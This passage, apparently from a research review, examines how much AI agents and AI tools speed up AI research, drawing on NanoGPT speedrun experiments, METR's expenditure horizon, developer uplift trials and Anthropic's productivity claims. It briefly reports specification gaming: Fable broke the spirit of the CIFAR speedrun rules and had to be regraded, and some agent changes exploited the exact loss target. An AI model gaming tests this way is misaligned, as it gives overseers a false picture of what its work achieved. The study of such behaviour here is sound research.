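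*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) offers a reason why a better improver often adds so little. The experiment used three different models to propose changes to one agent for tasks in the Go programming language. A small open model with 20 billion parameters achieved the same gains as Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far stronger model. All three models found that the main fault was the agent's own leftover files interfering with its tests. The proposing model has to be good enough to follow instructions and write working code, but further ability made no difference in this case. An improver's skill hardly affects the result when the available improvements are this easy to find. Skill should matter more once the obvious faults are gone, but we can't tell how much more from one agent in one language.

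## Agents and humans compared on the same training problem

Most self-improvement runs start from a deliberately simple agent, so easy improvements are plentiful, and nobody knows how much it would have cost for people to make the same progress. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, avoids both problems. Volunteers had already spent almost two years speeding up the training program when researchers gave it to agents. Enough is known about the volunteers' work to roughly estimate its cost, so human and agent research can be compared in dollars.

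### The contest

Contestants train a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, until its loss on unseen web text falls to 3.28. The target and the hardware, a machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors, are fixed, but contestants may change almost everything else, including the model's architecture, the optimiser and the low-level code. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 90 seconds, a 33-fold speedup.

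METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, classified the first 77 records by how original each idea was and where it came from. Fairly shallow ideas, such as adopting a newly released software library, made the program about 21 times faster. Deeper ideas made it a further 1.5 times faster or so, bringing the total gain by then to 31-fold. By source, techniques taken directly from published papers or libraries made the program 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work 3.0 times, and inventions made for the contest 1.6 times.

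The inventions matter out of proportion to their share. Muon, an optimiser a contestant developed in 2024, cut training time by 21 percent. Developers of much larger models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, later adopted it. The contest is thus real pretraining research on a small scale, although many of its tricks probably help only at that scale.

By record 19, in January 2025, the contestants had used most of the existing techniques they could borrow. A third of later records used newly invented techniques, compared with only one of the first 20. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a record that stayed near three minutes until July 2025 and then fell by a fifth within three months. Progress may have paused because few people were looking for improvements, rather than because ideas had become harder to find. Telling which explanation is right would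 require knowing how many hours of work went into each gain.

### The price of human progress

METR estimated those hours in two ways. First, it interviewed two contestants who had set 25 of the 82 records and asked them about six records in detail. Together, those six made the program 9.8 percent faster and took about 142 hours, or about 14 hours per 1 percent. The contestants said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

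METR also had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the effort behind every record from the code changes and the accompanying discussion. The model's estimates for the six records were too low in total, so METR multiplied all the estimates by 1.58. This gives about 1,650 hours of work over the whole contest, or roughly $250,000 at $150 an hour.

The first 19 records cost about $50,000 of this, or about $200 for each 1 percent gain in speed. After that, each 1 percent took about 16 hours, or $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. These figures are consistent. At $2,500 each, the remaining $200,000 pays for 80 gains, and 80 successive cuts of 1 percent shorten the training time by 55 percent, close to the 57 percent that contestants achieved.

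The total is highly uncertain. The correction factor was calibrated against only six records, and its 95 percent interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which alone puts the total anywhere between about 1,100 and 2,700 hours. For one record, the contestant reported 40 hours of work and the language model estimated about 7. The total also leaves out time spent thinking and chatting about ideas, which one contestant put at some 500 hours over the year, nearly a third of METR's figure for everybody. It also excludes the work of researchers whose papers contestants drew on and of people who tried to set a record and failed.

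These omissions all make human progress look cheaper than it was. METR also leaves out the contestants' spending on computing, but that was only $3,000 to $4,000 each for all their records. Unless $150 an hour is far too high a wage, the true cost of a 1 percent gain is more likely above $2,500 than below it.

### The expenditure horizon

An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a human achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent achieves more at smaller budgets and the human at larger ones. The budget covers human wages, the agent's use of a language model, and the computing time for its experiments.

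The measure assumes that agents are ahead at first and then slow down more than people do. METR cites RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from 2024, as an early example. Agents did better than human experts on small budgets and worse on large ones, so their progress curves crossed. RE-Bench reported the curves but did not use the crossing point as a measure of ability. If agents no longer slowed down more than people, the curves would not cross and the horizon would be undefined. METR notes that if this happened throughout frontier AI research, that research would count as automated under many definitions.

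In July 2026, METR reported runs with six models on the speedrun. Each agent started from record 78, set in March at 85.56 seconds, and could use 32 processors and spend up to $10,000 over five days. In most runs, 70 to 90 percent of the money went to experiments. Because training times vary by chance, METR reran every solution that appeared to make progress at least 40 times.

The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished in these repeats, so both models had horizons of $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 made the program about 1 percent faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, as much as one or two human records.

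METR tested how much these two models' horizons depend on the assumed price of human work. The table also shows the gain the agent had made when the curves crossed, which is each horizon divided by that price.

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain at that point | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
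| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

Raising the assumed price of human work from $2,500 to $10,000 increases the horizons about fourfold but hardly changes the gains, because by then both agents had almost stopped finding improvements. The estimate of human effort, if it is wrong, is probably too low. The finding that these agents could add between 1 and 1.5 percent is therefore much more reliable than any dollar figure for the horizon. If human work cost much less than METR assumes, the horizons would shrink to almost nothing.

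METR considers its harness inefficient because the agents ran many unnecessary experiments, but a more efficient one would not have changed the horizon much. Even if Opus 4.8 had found its 1.5 percent improvement for free, people could have matched it for $3,750. The agent was limited by the number of improvements it could find, whatever it spent.

Some of the improvements were also of little use. METR asked the contest's maintainer which ones he would accept into the shared program. He estimated that about 70 percent of the ideas were acceptable, but these accounted for only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. Counting only the acceptable ideas, the gains were roughly 0.9 percent for Opus 4.8 and 0.5 percent for GPT-5.5. These figures are fairer to compare with the human records, which all had to pass the same review.

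The maintainer's favourite change was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the processors, which the agent came up with by studying where each training step lost time. Opus 4.8's best change shortened the training schedule and gave more of it to the final stage, which uses longer stretches of text. The maintainer rejected changes that worked only because of the exact target, such as switching off learning in part of the network just before the loss reached 3.28. He described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs" and thought it would be less useful for other models.

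METR's agents started from record 78, which already contained improvements by other agents, so there were fewer left to find. But agents that start from an older record may remember what people did next. METR discarded runs that began at record 12 for this reason, after Opus 4.7 proposed several later records as "known" improvements. None of the models showed any knowledge of records after number 78, but their developers may still have trained them on the contest, which would inflate their scores. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said whether it did.

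### How fast agents are improving

The human figure helps show how large these results are, but each result describes particular models at a particular time. A year earlier, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether agents based on two reasoning models, R1 and o3-mini, could reproduce successive human records. The agents failed to match the human speed-ups, even with detailed explanations of the code changes.

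By early 2026, specialised agents had contributed to four official records. *Aster* (2026) gives the gains for three of them as 0.9, 1.3 and 1.6 percent, the last from its own agent. The fourth agent, Station, found that one of the program's settings had had no effect for months, which the human contestants had missed. Each record also credits a person, so the agents may have had a good deal of help. Later, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*, an automated system from the company Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. At METR's price, people would have charged about $6,900 for that gain, twice the longest horizon in METR's runs. Calculating a horizon for Recursive's system would also require knowing how much the system spent.

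Models newer than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 do considerably better on similar problems. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026 by the AI company Prime Intellect, covers 153 runs on another track of the speedrun. Contestants on this track may change only the optimiser and related settings, and the score is the number of training steps needed to reach the same loss. The agents had eight processors, no internet access and up to about eight days. They started at 3,290 steps, and the best human result was 2,600.

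| Model | Best result (steps) | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

Fable 5 closed twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8, METR's best performer. Chance doesn't explain this, since two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, or 8 percent of the gap. Fable 5 ran for much longer than the others, but it and Opus 5 still led when Prime Intellect compared the models at equal running time, number of experiments or amount of generated text.

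These scores show that METR's figures were out of date within weeks, but they can't be converted into an expenditure horizon. Prime Intellect gives no dollar cost for the runs or for the human work on this track. It also reports only the best of several attempts by each model, and the agents started much further from the human record than METR's did.

Another contest gives the same impression. Contestants try to minimise the time needed to train a program to recognise images from *CIFAR-10*, a standard collection of small images. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the record of 1.98 seconds, while Fable reduced it to 1.83. Fable also broke the spirit of the rules in places, so people had to regrade its solution.

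Even so, Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of its runs. Weak and strong models tried much the same ideas, all close to published ones. The strong models were better experimenters. They repeated borderline tests, removed components that had stopped helping, and retried rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed. One late retry saved Fable 5 another 31 steps.

### The apple-picking model

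Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why a laboratory would not get twice the gain by running an agent twice, even if the agent can beat a person when each has $1,000 to spend. They compare improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them, while an agent picks the low ones quickly and cannot reach the rest.

Let s be the share of improvements within the agent's reach. People find a given improvement at rate h per dollar, and agents find those within their reach at rate a. After spending x_H on people and x_A on agents, the share of improvements still to be found is

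s · e^(−h·x_H − a·x_A) + (1−s) · e^(−h·x_H)

The first term covers the easier improvements, which both agents and people can find, and the second covers the harder ones, which only people can find. However much a laboratory spends on agents alone, the share of improvements still to be found never falls below 1−s, the share that only people can find. A second run of the same agent searches the same easier improvements, most of which have already been found.

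Suppose that the agent can reach a fifth of the improvements. People find 1 percent of what remains with their first $1,000, and the agent is ten times as fast per dollar within its range. The agent then does better than people on any budget up to about $18,400, which is its expenditure horizon. But a sensible laboratory would switch to people much sooner, when the next dollar buys as much from a person as from the agent. That happens at an agent spending of

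(1/a) · ln[ s·(a−h) / ((1−s)·h) ]

which here is about $8,100. People would have needed about $11,800 to get as far, so the agent has saved $3,700, a fifth of its horizon. METR makes the same point about its own measure: the horizon is easier to estimate than the saving, but usually exaggerates what an agent is worth.

The model also implies that an agent's horizon depends on who worked on the problem before. Human work removes low and high apples in the same proportion, so it doesn't change how agents compare with people. Earlier work by agents removes only low apples, which shortens the next agent's horizon.

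For AI research as a whole, the model predicts a jump in progress with each new generation of agents rather than a lasting acceleration. A stronger generation finds the improvements that were beyond earlier agents but within its own reach until it runs out of them, and people then go on finding improvements at the same proportional rate as before. Most models of automated research instead assume that AI multiplies the output of human researchers or replaces them, and in both cases the faster pace persists.

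Progress can still sustain itself if finding improvements makes agents able to find harder ones. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, each generation's reach, meaning the hardest improvement it can find, rises in proportion to the total number of improvements found so far, once that total has passed a minimum. Growth then continues without people only if there are enough improvements just beyond the current reach for each gain in reach to lead to a larger one. This condition plays the same role as r > 1 in the Jones law, and it concerns improvements that no current agent has reached.

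METR's results fit the model fairly well. The agents' curves flatten, and most of their changes are minor adjustments. The same limit could explain why AIDE² ended near the same grade whichever agent led its search. Cunningham and Shetty cite an experiment on a training program that fewer people had tried to improve. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for two days on his own small training program. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11 percent.

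The upper limit of the agents' ability is less clear. Cunningham and Shetty put the agents of March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another, and call the evidence for the longer figure very loose. METR's longest horizon, $3,300, corresponds to 22 hours of human work, but it comes from a single heavily optimised problem.

The evidence that agents find only shallow improvements is also weaker than it looks. The four official records with an agent's name on them were all shallow or moderate, but METR says the same of a random sample of recent human records. Because the model defines a low apple as any improvement that an agent can find, a flattening curve alone does not test the model. Testing its predictions about different starting points and repeated runs could prove it wrong, but no published experiment has done so systematically.

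An earlier experiment at Prime Intellect supports the model but also exposes a gap in it. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents running GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 worked on the optimiser track for two weeks, with about 14,000 processor-hours and some 100 human interventions. They got the step count down to 2,930, against a human baseline of 2,990. Their success depended on combining and tuning methods that human contestants had just published. When the rules required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on its baseline.

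So people's discoveries gave the agents more to do by bringing new improvements within their reach. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge this effect but leave it out of their equations. If the equations included it, agents would add something to every human discovery instead of supplying a single jump per generation. Their contribution would still depend on how fast people made discoveries.

### Two readings of the human record

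The speedrun also provides a new estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, but the two ways of calculating it give completely different results. Both use the records after number 19, over which training speed, used here as a proxy for algorithmic efficiency (A), rose by a factor of 2.3.

One way to estimate r is to compare the 2.3-fold speedup with the growth in cumulative effort, which rose fivefold, from $50,000 to $250,000. Speed doubled about 1.2 times while effort doubled about 2.3 times, so each doubling of effort produced about 0.5 doublings of speed. This suggests an r of about 0.5, well below the threshold for accelerating progress.

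The other way is to check whether each 1 percent gain in speed became more expensive. METR estimates that the cost stayed near $2,500 while the speed doubled. In the Jones law, the research effort needed for the same proportional gain rises with A^β, so doubling the speed multiplies that effort by 2^β. If the cost was flat, then 2^β was about 1, β was close to 0, and r = λ/β was extremely large.

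The contradiction comes from what each calculation assumes about the state of knowledge at record 19. With λ = 1 and θ = 1, the Jones law adds up over time to

A^β = A₀^β + β · (cumulative effort)

where A₀ is the efficiency at the start and the effort counts only from then on. When A₀ is small enough to ignore, A is proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power 1/β, and the ratio of doublings gives r directly. Cunningham and Shetty state this assumption when they use that formula. When A₀ is large, the same added effort is a small addition to a large stock of knowledge. The fivefold rise in recorded spending then says little about how much total effort has grown.

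The estimate of r therefore depends on how much effort had already gone into the program at record 19. The table shows how much earlier effort different values of r would imply, given the observed 2.3-fold gain from another $200,000 of work.

| r | β | Earlier effort behind record 19 | Rise in the cost of 1% by record 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 1.9 | $50,000 | 5.0-fold |
| 1 | 1 | $150,000 | 2.3-fold |
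| 2 | 0.5 | $380,000 | 1.5-fold |
| 5 | 0.2 | $1.1 million | 1.2-fold |
| Infinite | 0 | Unlimited | None |

The top row is hard to believe. It assumes that $50,000 paid for everything in the program at record 19, but that sum covers only the contestants' labour. Much of what they used came from years of published research, and METR points out that most of the work behind the early records was done elsewhere. A fivefold rise in the cost of each 1 percent should also have been noticeable, even in rough data.

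A β of exactly zero is no better supported. The language model's estimates of effort are almost unrelated to a record's place in the sequence or the size of its gain. The flat trend in effort per 1 percent improvement therefore mostly reflects the fact that the average percentage improvement per record has stayed the same. In the six cases that contestants described, each 1 percent improvement took from about 4 to 53 hours. Data this scattered could easily hide a doubling of the true effort per 1 percent, which would make β about 0.8 and r about 1.2.

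Ideas could have been getting scarcer while other changes kept the cost down. The two contestants said that fewer ideas remained, but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to compensate. Outside researchers also kept publishing techniques, and most records after number 19 still borrowed from existing work. METR doubts that the cost would stay flat over a wider range.

A doubling of speed is too small a gain to measure β with data of this quality. Over a 2.3-fold gain, the effort needed for a further 1 percent speedup rises by a factor of 1.2 if β is 0.2 and 2.3 if β is 1, and either increase could be mistaken for noise. Over a hundredfold gain, it would rise by factors of 2.5 and 100, and even a crude record of working hours would distinguish the two values.

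## Studies of how much AI speeds up researchers

Estimating r from the speedrun was hard partly because nobody had recorded how much effort went into it. Uplift studies measure how much effort AI adds, but not how much progress the added effort eventually produces, which is r. AI could triple every researcher's output in a field that was running out of ideas, or barely help in a field that still had many.

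"Uplift" also has several meanings, four of which Ryan Greenblatt separates in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026). An uplift of 4 could mean that AI is worth as much to a company as having all its staff work four times as fast at everything, which he calls serial acceleration. It could mean that AI is worth as much as having four times as many staff, which is a smaller benefit whenever λ is below 1. It could also mean that last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI, or that AI did three quarters of the work. The last two can be true of a company whose research has barely sped up, if its staff now spend their time on jobs that AI makes easy.

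### METR's randomised trial

The best-controlled measurement dates from early 2025, and the tools it tested are long out of date. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 programmers, each of whom had worked on a large open-source project for years, five on average. They listed tasks they intended to do, such as bug fixes and new features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. Tasks took about two hours each, and METR paid the programmers $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

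Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), so the developers worked at about 0.84 times their normal speed. Beforehand they had expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. They misjudged AI's effect even though they were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would be long. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting cuts of 39 and 38 percent.

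The tasks were fixed before the coin flip because AI can change what people produce as well as how fast they work. Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code, saved changes or submissions for review, and found increases of 14 to 51 percent. In METR's trial, developers wrote 47 percent more lines per hour of predicted work when they could use AI, so counting lines would have shown a large gain even though they were working more slowly.

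Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including that the developers knew their code very well, that the projects averaged more than a million lines, and that the developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. These conditions are unusual, and the researchers say their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects and in unfamiliar code, which probably describes a good deal of research programming. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence about AI laboratories, even those of 2025. The gap between developers' measured speed and what they believed it to be is more worrying, because most later evidence consists of people's beliefs about their own speed.

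### How the follow-up broke down

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less, with a confidence interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. These estimates mean the developers worked about 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast with AI, but both intervals include no effect.

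METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless states that newer models materially speed developers up. It bases this more on the developers and tasks missing from the study than on the measured times. More developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

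If developers withhold even a few tasks that AI would speed up greatly, experimenters can miss most of the effect. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10 percent of the time, and one twenty-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to about 18, a saving of 52 percent. If the developer withholds the long task, the experimenters observe a saving of 10 percent.

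Task times were also hard to measure when developers used several agents at once. A developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another while waiting has no obvious way to say how long the first one took. If three tasks run side by side for three hours, the developer could log three hours or one hour for each, which changes the measured effect of AI threefold. METR judged this problem less serious than the missing tasks. METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred some people. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

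METR concludes that its raw figures are probably a lower bound on the speedup. That is likely, but developers' refusals to work without AI are weaker evidence of a speedup than they seem. Developers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and the first trial had shown that developers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. Some participants in that trial also said that working with AI took less effort, which is a good reason to prefer it even if it saves no time.

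No simple design change fixes this. Randomizing which developers may use AI, instead of which tasks they may use it on, would stop developers from withholding tasks, but more of them would refuse to take part. METR is also considering short, intensive experiments with better pay, and a return to fixed tasks chosen by the experimenters.

An easier method lets people keep using AI. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own technical staff, who used the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff had spent. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to about 13. They apply only to work that the staff chose to give to the agent, and some of it may have been work that nobody would have done by hand.

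### What researchers say about their own output

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. It asked separately about speed and value because AI changes which tasks people take on. For example, a researcher might spend a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. That week's work would have taken 3.9 weeks without AI (0.9 + 0.1 × 30), even if the website adds almost nothing to the research.

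METR asked three questions about value: how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of the respondent working without AI the team would need as a replacement, and what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI. The median estimates of the increase in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, compared with 3 times for speed. On one of the value questions, respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

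Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to finish a long questionnaire. METR's staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR was able to examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

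The first trial offers a rough check on the survey's figure for March 2025, because it covers the same period. Survey respondents remembered working 1.3 times as fast with AI, and trial participants believed they were working 1.25 times as fast. The participants' measured speed was 0.84 times their speed without AI, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. If survey respondents overestimated by the same factor a year later, a reported speedup of 2 would be a real speedup of about 1.3, and a reported 1.4 would be no gain. This illustrates how large the bias could be, but it isn't reliable enough to use as a correction, because the people and tools were different and the error may have shrunk as people gained experience.

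The best-known self-report comes from Anthropic. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which described the model's tests, put the average productivity gain among technical staff at about 4 times. According to METR, Anthropic polled 130 people on its messaging system. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) that employees estimated how much more output they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The restriction to those projects excludes the website in the example above, if people answering a quick poll paid attention to it.

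Favaro and Clark think the true gain was probably somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought about the biases involved. Greenblatt thinks it was probably much lower. He guesses that serial acceleration is about 1.55, and he thinks well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. According to the system card, staff credited the model with several major research contributions in the first weeks of use, but each turned out to be smaller or different when Anthropic looked into it. In some cases, the model had carefully carried out a method that a person had specified.

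In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR criticised an Anthropic survey about an earlier model for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

### Eight times as much code

Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions. Favaro and Clark report that in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the merged code. They call the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code but not its quality.

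Even eight times as much good code would not mean eight times as much research. Suppose that a researcher spends half the time coding, that AI makes coding eight times as fast, and that reading, planning and interpreting results go no faster than before. A project that took eight hours now takes four hours of other work and half an hour of coding. That is 4.5 hours, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s,

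overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. When p is one half, the speed-up cannot exceed 2, even if coding takes no time. Favaro and Clark say Anthropic has already run into this effect, because people cannot review code as quickly as Claude now writes it.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the eightfold rise in code nevertheless points to a gain of more than 2. The researcher in the example finishes 1.8 times as many projects and therefore writes 1.8 times as much code. If every project needed a fixed amount of code, the researcher's code output could at most double, but Anthropic's rose eightfold. If the code was worth writing, researchers must be using more of it per project in place of something else, perhaps by running ten analyses instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

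To make this precise, Kwa uses the same kind of formula that Whitfill and Wu applied to compute and labour. Here the two inputs are code and all other work, and σ measures how easily one replaces the other. Let β be the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, M the rise in code output, g the speed-up per hour of coding, and U the researcher's overall uplift. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the Jones law.) If researchers divide their time sensibly and AI does nothing for their other work, then

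U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

When σ is 1, these reduce to U = M^β. If β is 1/2 and M is 8, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.83. For other values of σ, one can solve for the g that would produce eight times as much code.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding, g | Share of time now spent coding | Overall uplift, U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
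| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes down the table because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on it, so output can rise eightfold only if coding has become extremely fast, which frees a lot of time. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a modest speed-up is enough for the same increase. The close agreement is partly luck, because near σ = 1 the effects cancel when M is e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure is 8.

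Kwa also considers that AI may speed up the writing of routine code far more than that of critical code. This lowers the estimate from 2.83 to between 2.3 and 2.7, and his central guess is about 2.5. If AI made everything except coding 1.3 times as fast, the original 2.83 would rise to 3.2.

### Objections to the estimate

The formulas count a line of code written in 2026 as equal to one written in 2024. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI allowed wrote about 1.83 times as many lines on the tasks where it was allowed (interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise, and the uplift in Kwa's version with routine and critical code falls to between 1.8 and 2.1.

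Kwa replies that wordiness cannot explain most of the rise. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, and later reached 5.8 times and then 8 times. AI was already writing most of the code at the end of 2025, and newer models don't seem to be much more verbose. This is a reasonable answer for the later growth, but it doesn't rule out wordiness as the cause of the first 2.5-fold rise. If wordiness caused all of that first rise, a 3.2-fold rise would remain, and the simple formula would give an uplift of 1.8.

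Some of the new code is also of little use. Kwa's colleagues at METR have had agents chart every dependency between a project's tasks, and redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. One colleague, Nate Rush, thinks that if AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very low value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. The square root of 2.5 is about 1.6, almost exactly Greenblatt's guess.

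Readers of Kwa's post questioned the assumption that researchers spend their time sensibly. An eightfold rise in code could mean that code easily replaces other work, as Kwa infers, or that people now write more code than is good for their research. Kwa grants that coding with AI may simply be more fun. Another reader pointed out that much of Anthropic's new code probably goes into products such as Claude Code, which makes sense for the company but doesn't advance AI research. A developer reported that agents let a team test more product ideas at lower cost, but that good ideas turned up about as often as before.

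Anthropic could settle several of these disputes with data it already has or could easily collect. The share of time that researchers now spend coding would narrow the range of plausible values for σ, since the predicted share in the table varies from 17 to 83 percent for values of σ between 0.5 and 2. One reader suggested measuring padding by having an AI delete every line it could from samples of human and AI code without changing what the programs do. Until such data is available, Kwa's argument makes a strict bottleneck hard to believe. But correcting most of the known errors would lower the estimate, so 2.5 looks more like the upper end of a fair range than its middle. A range of 1.5 to 2.5 would allow for those errors.

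### From faster researchers to faster progress

Faster researchers still have to share the same computers. Greenblatt estimates the effect with a Cobb-Douglas formula in which S is the serial acceleration of staff and E the growth in compute for experiments:

pace of research = S^0.55 · E^0.45

If staff work four times as fast and compute is unchanged, research goes about 2.1 times as fast. He attributes two thirds of AI progress to this research and the rest to larger training runs, which the staff's speed doesn't affect. Overall progress is then 2/3 × 2.1 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times as fast.

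The exponent of 0.55 is a judgement, and Greenblatt finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The low end is close to staff's share of spending at AI companies, which is one third. The table applies both exponents to the estimates above, treating each estimate as a serial acceleration.

| Estimate of uplift | Uplift | Pace of research (exponent 0.55) | Pace of research (exponent 0.3) | AI progress (exponent 0.55) |
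|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess | 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.14 | 1.18 |
| METR's survey, highest value median | 2 | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.31 |
| Kwa's central guess | 2.5 | 1.66 | 1.32 | 1.44 |
| Anthropic's staff poll | 4 | 2.14 | 1.52 | 1.76 |

Anthropic's claims that its staff are four times as productive and that progress is less than twice as fast are therefore compatible. Its system card puts the overall speedup below 2x and states that reaching 2x would take roughly ten times the observed uplift, or about 40x. Greenblatt's formula requires an uplift of only about 5.3x. Using the same exponents, Kwa gets 3.5x for research alone, which leaves out the contribution of larger training runs. In this kind of formula, Anthropic's figure would imply an exponent for labour of about 0.19 if it refers to research alone, or 0.25 if a third of progress comes from larger training runs. Both are below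 the range Greenblatt considers plausible. Anthropic has not published its method, so outsiders can't tell whether it has evidence that labour matters so little or doubts that the reported fourfold productivity gain is really that large.

More surveys of researchers would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about how much faster a laboratory progresses when its staff work faster. METR's later assessment of Anthropic avoided having to estimate this by looking at how quickly the company's models improved.

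## Measured speed-ups at whole AI laboratories

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from mid-August to the end of October 2026, to find out whether AI had helped the company improve its models faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

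METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with clear answers) about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or to 3, and it considers the link between these tasks and broader real-world ability uncertain. AP (2026) omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks, reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

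The main evidence is a capability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval assumes METR's method, and other defensible ways of analysing the same benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9.

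The estimated speed-up depends heavily on where the analyst places the break in the trend. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it estimated a speed-up of 1.86 if the break came with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 if it came one model later, with Opus 4.6. So few models follow the later break that a single strong release can dominate the slope.

Unreleased models make the case stronger. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. The newer internal models continue the steeper trend, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders cannot run those models, so they cannot check the scores. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so fewer tests can distinguish the best models.

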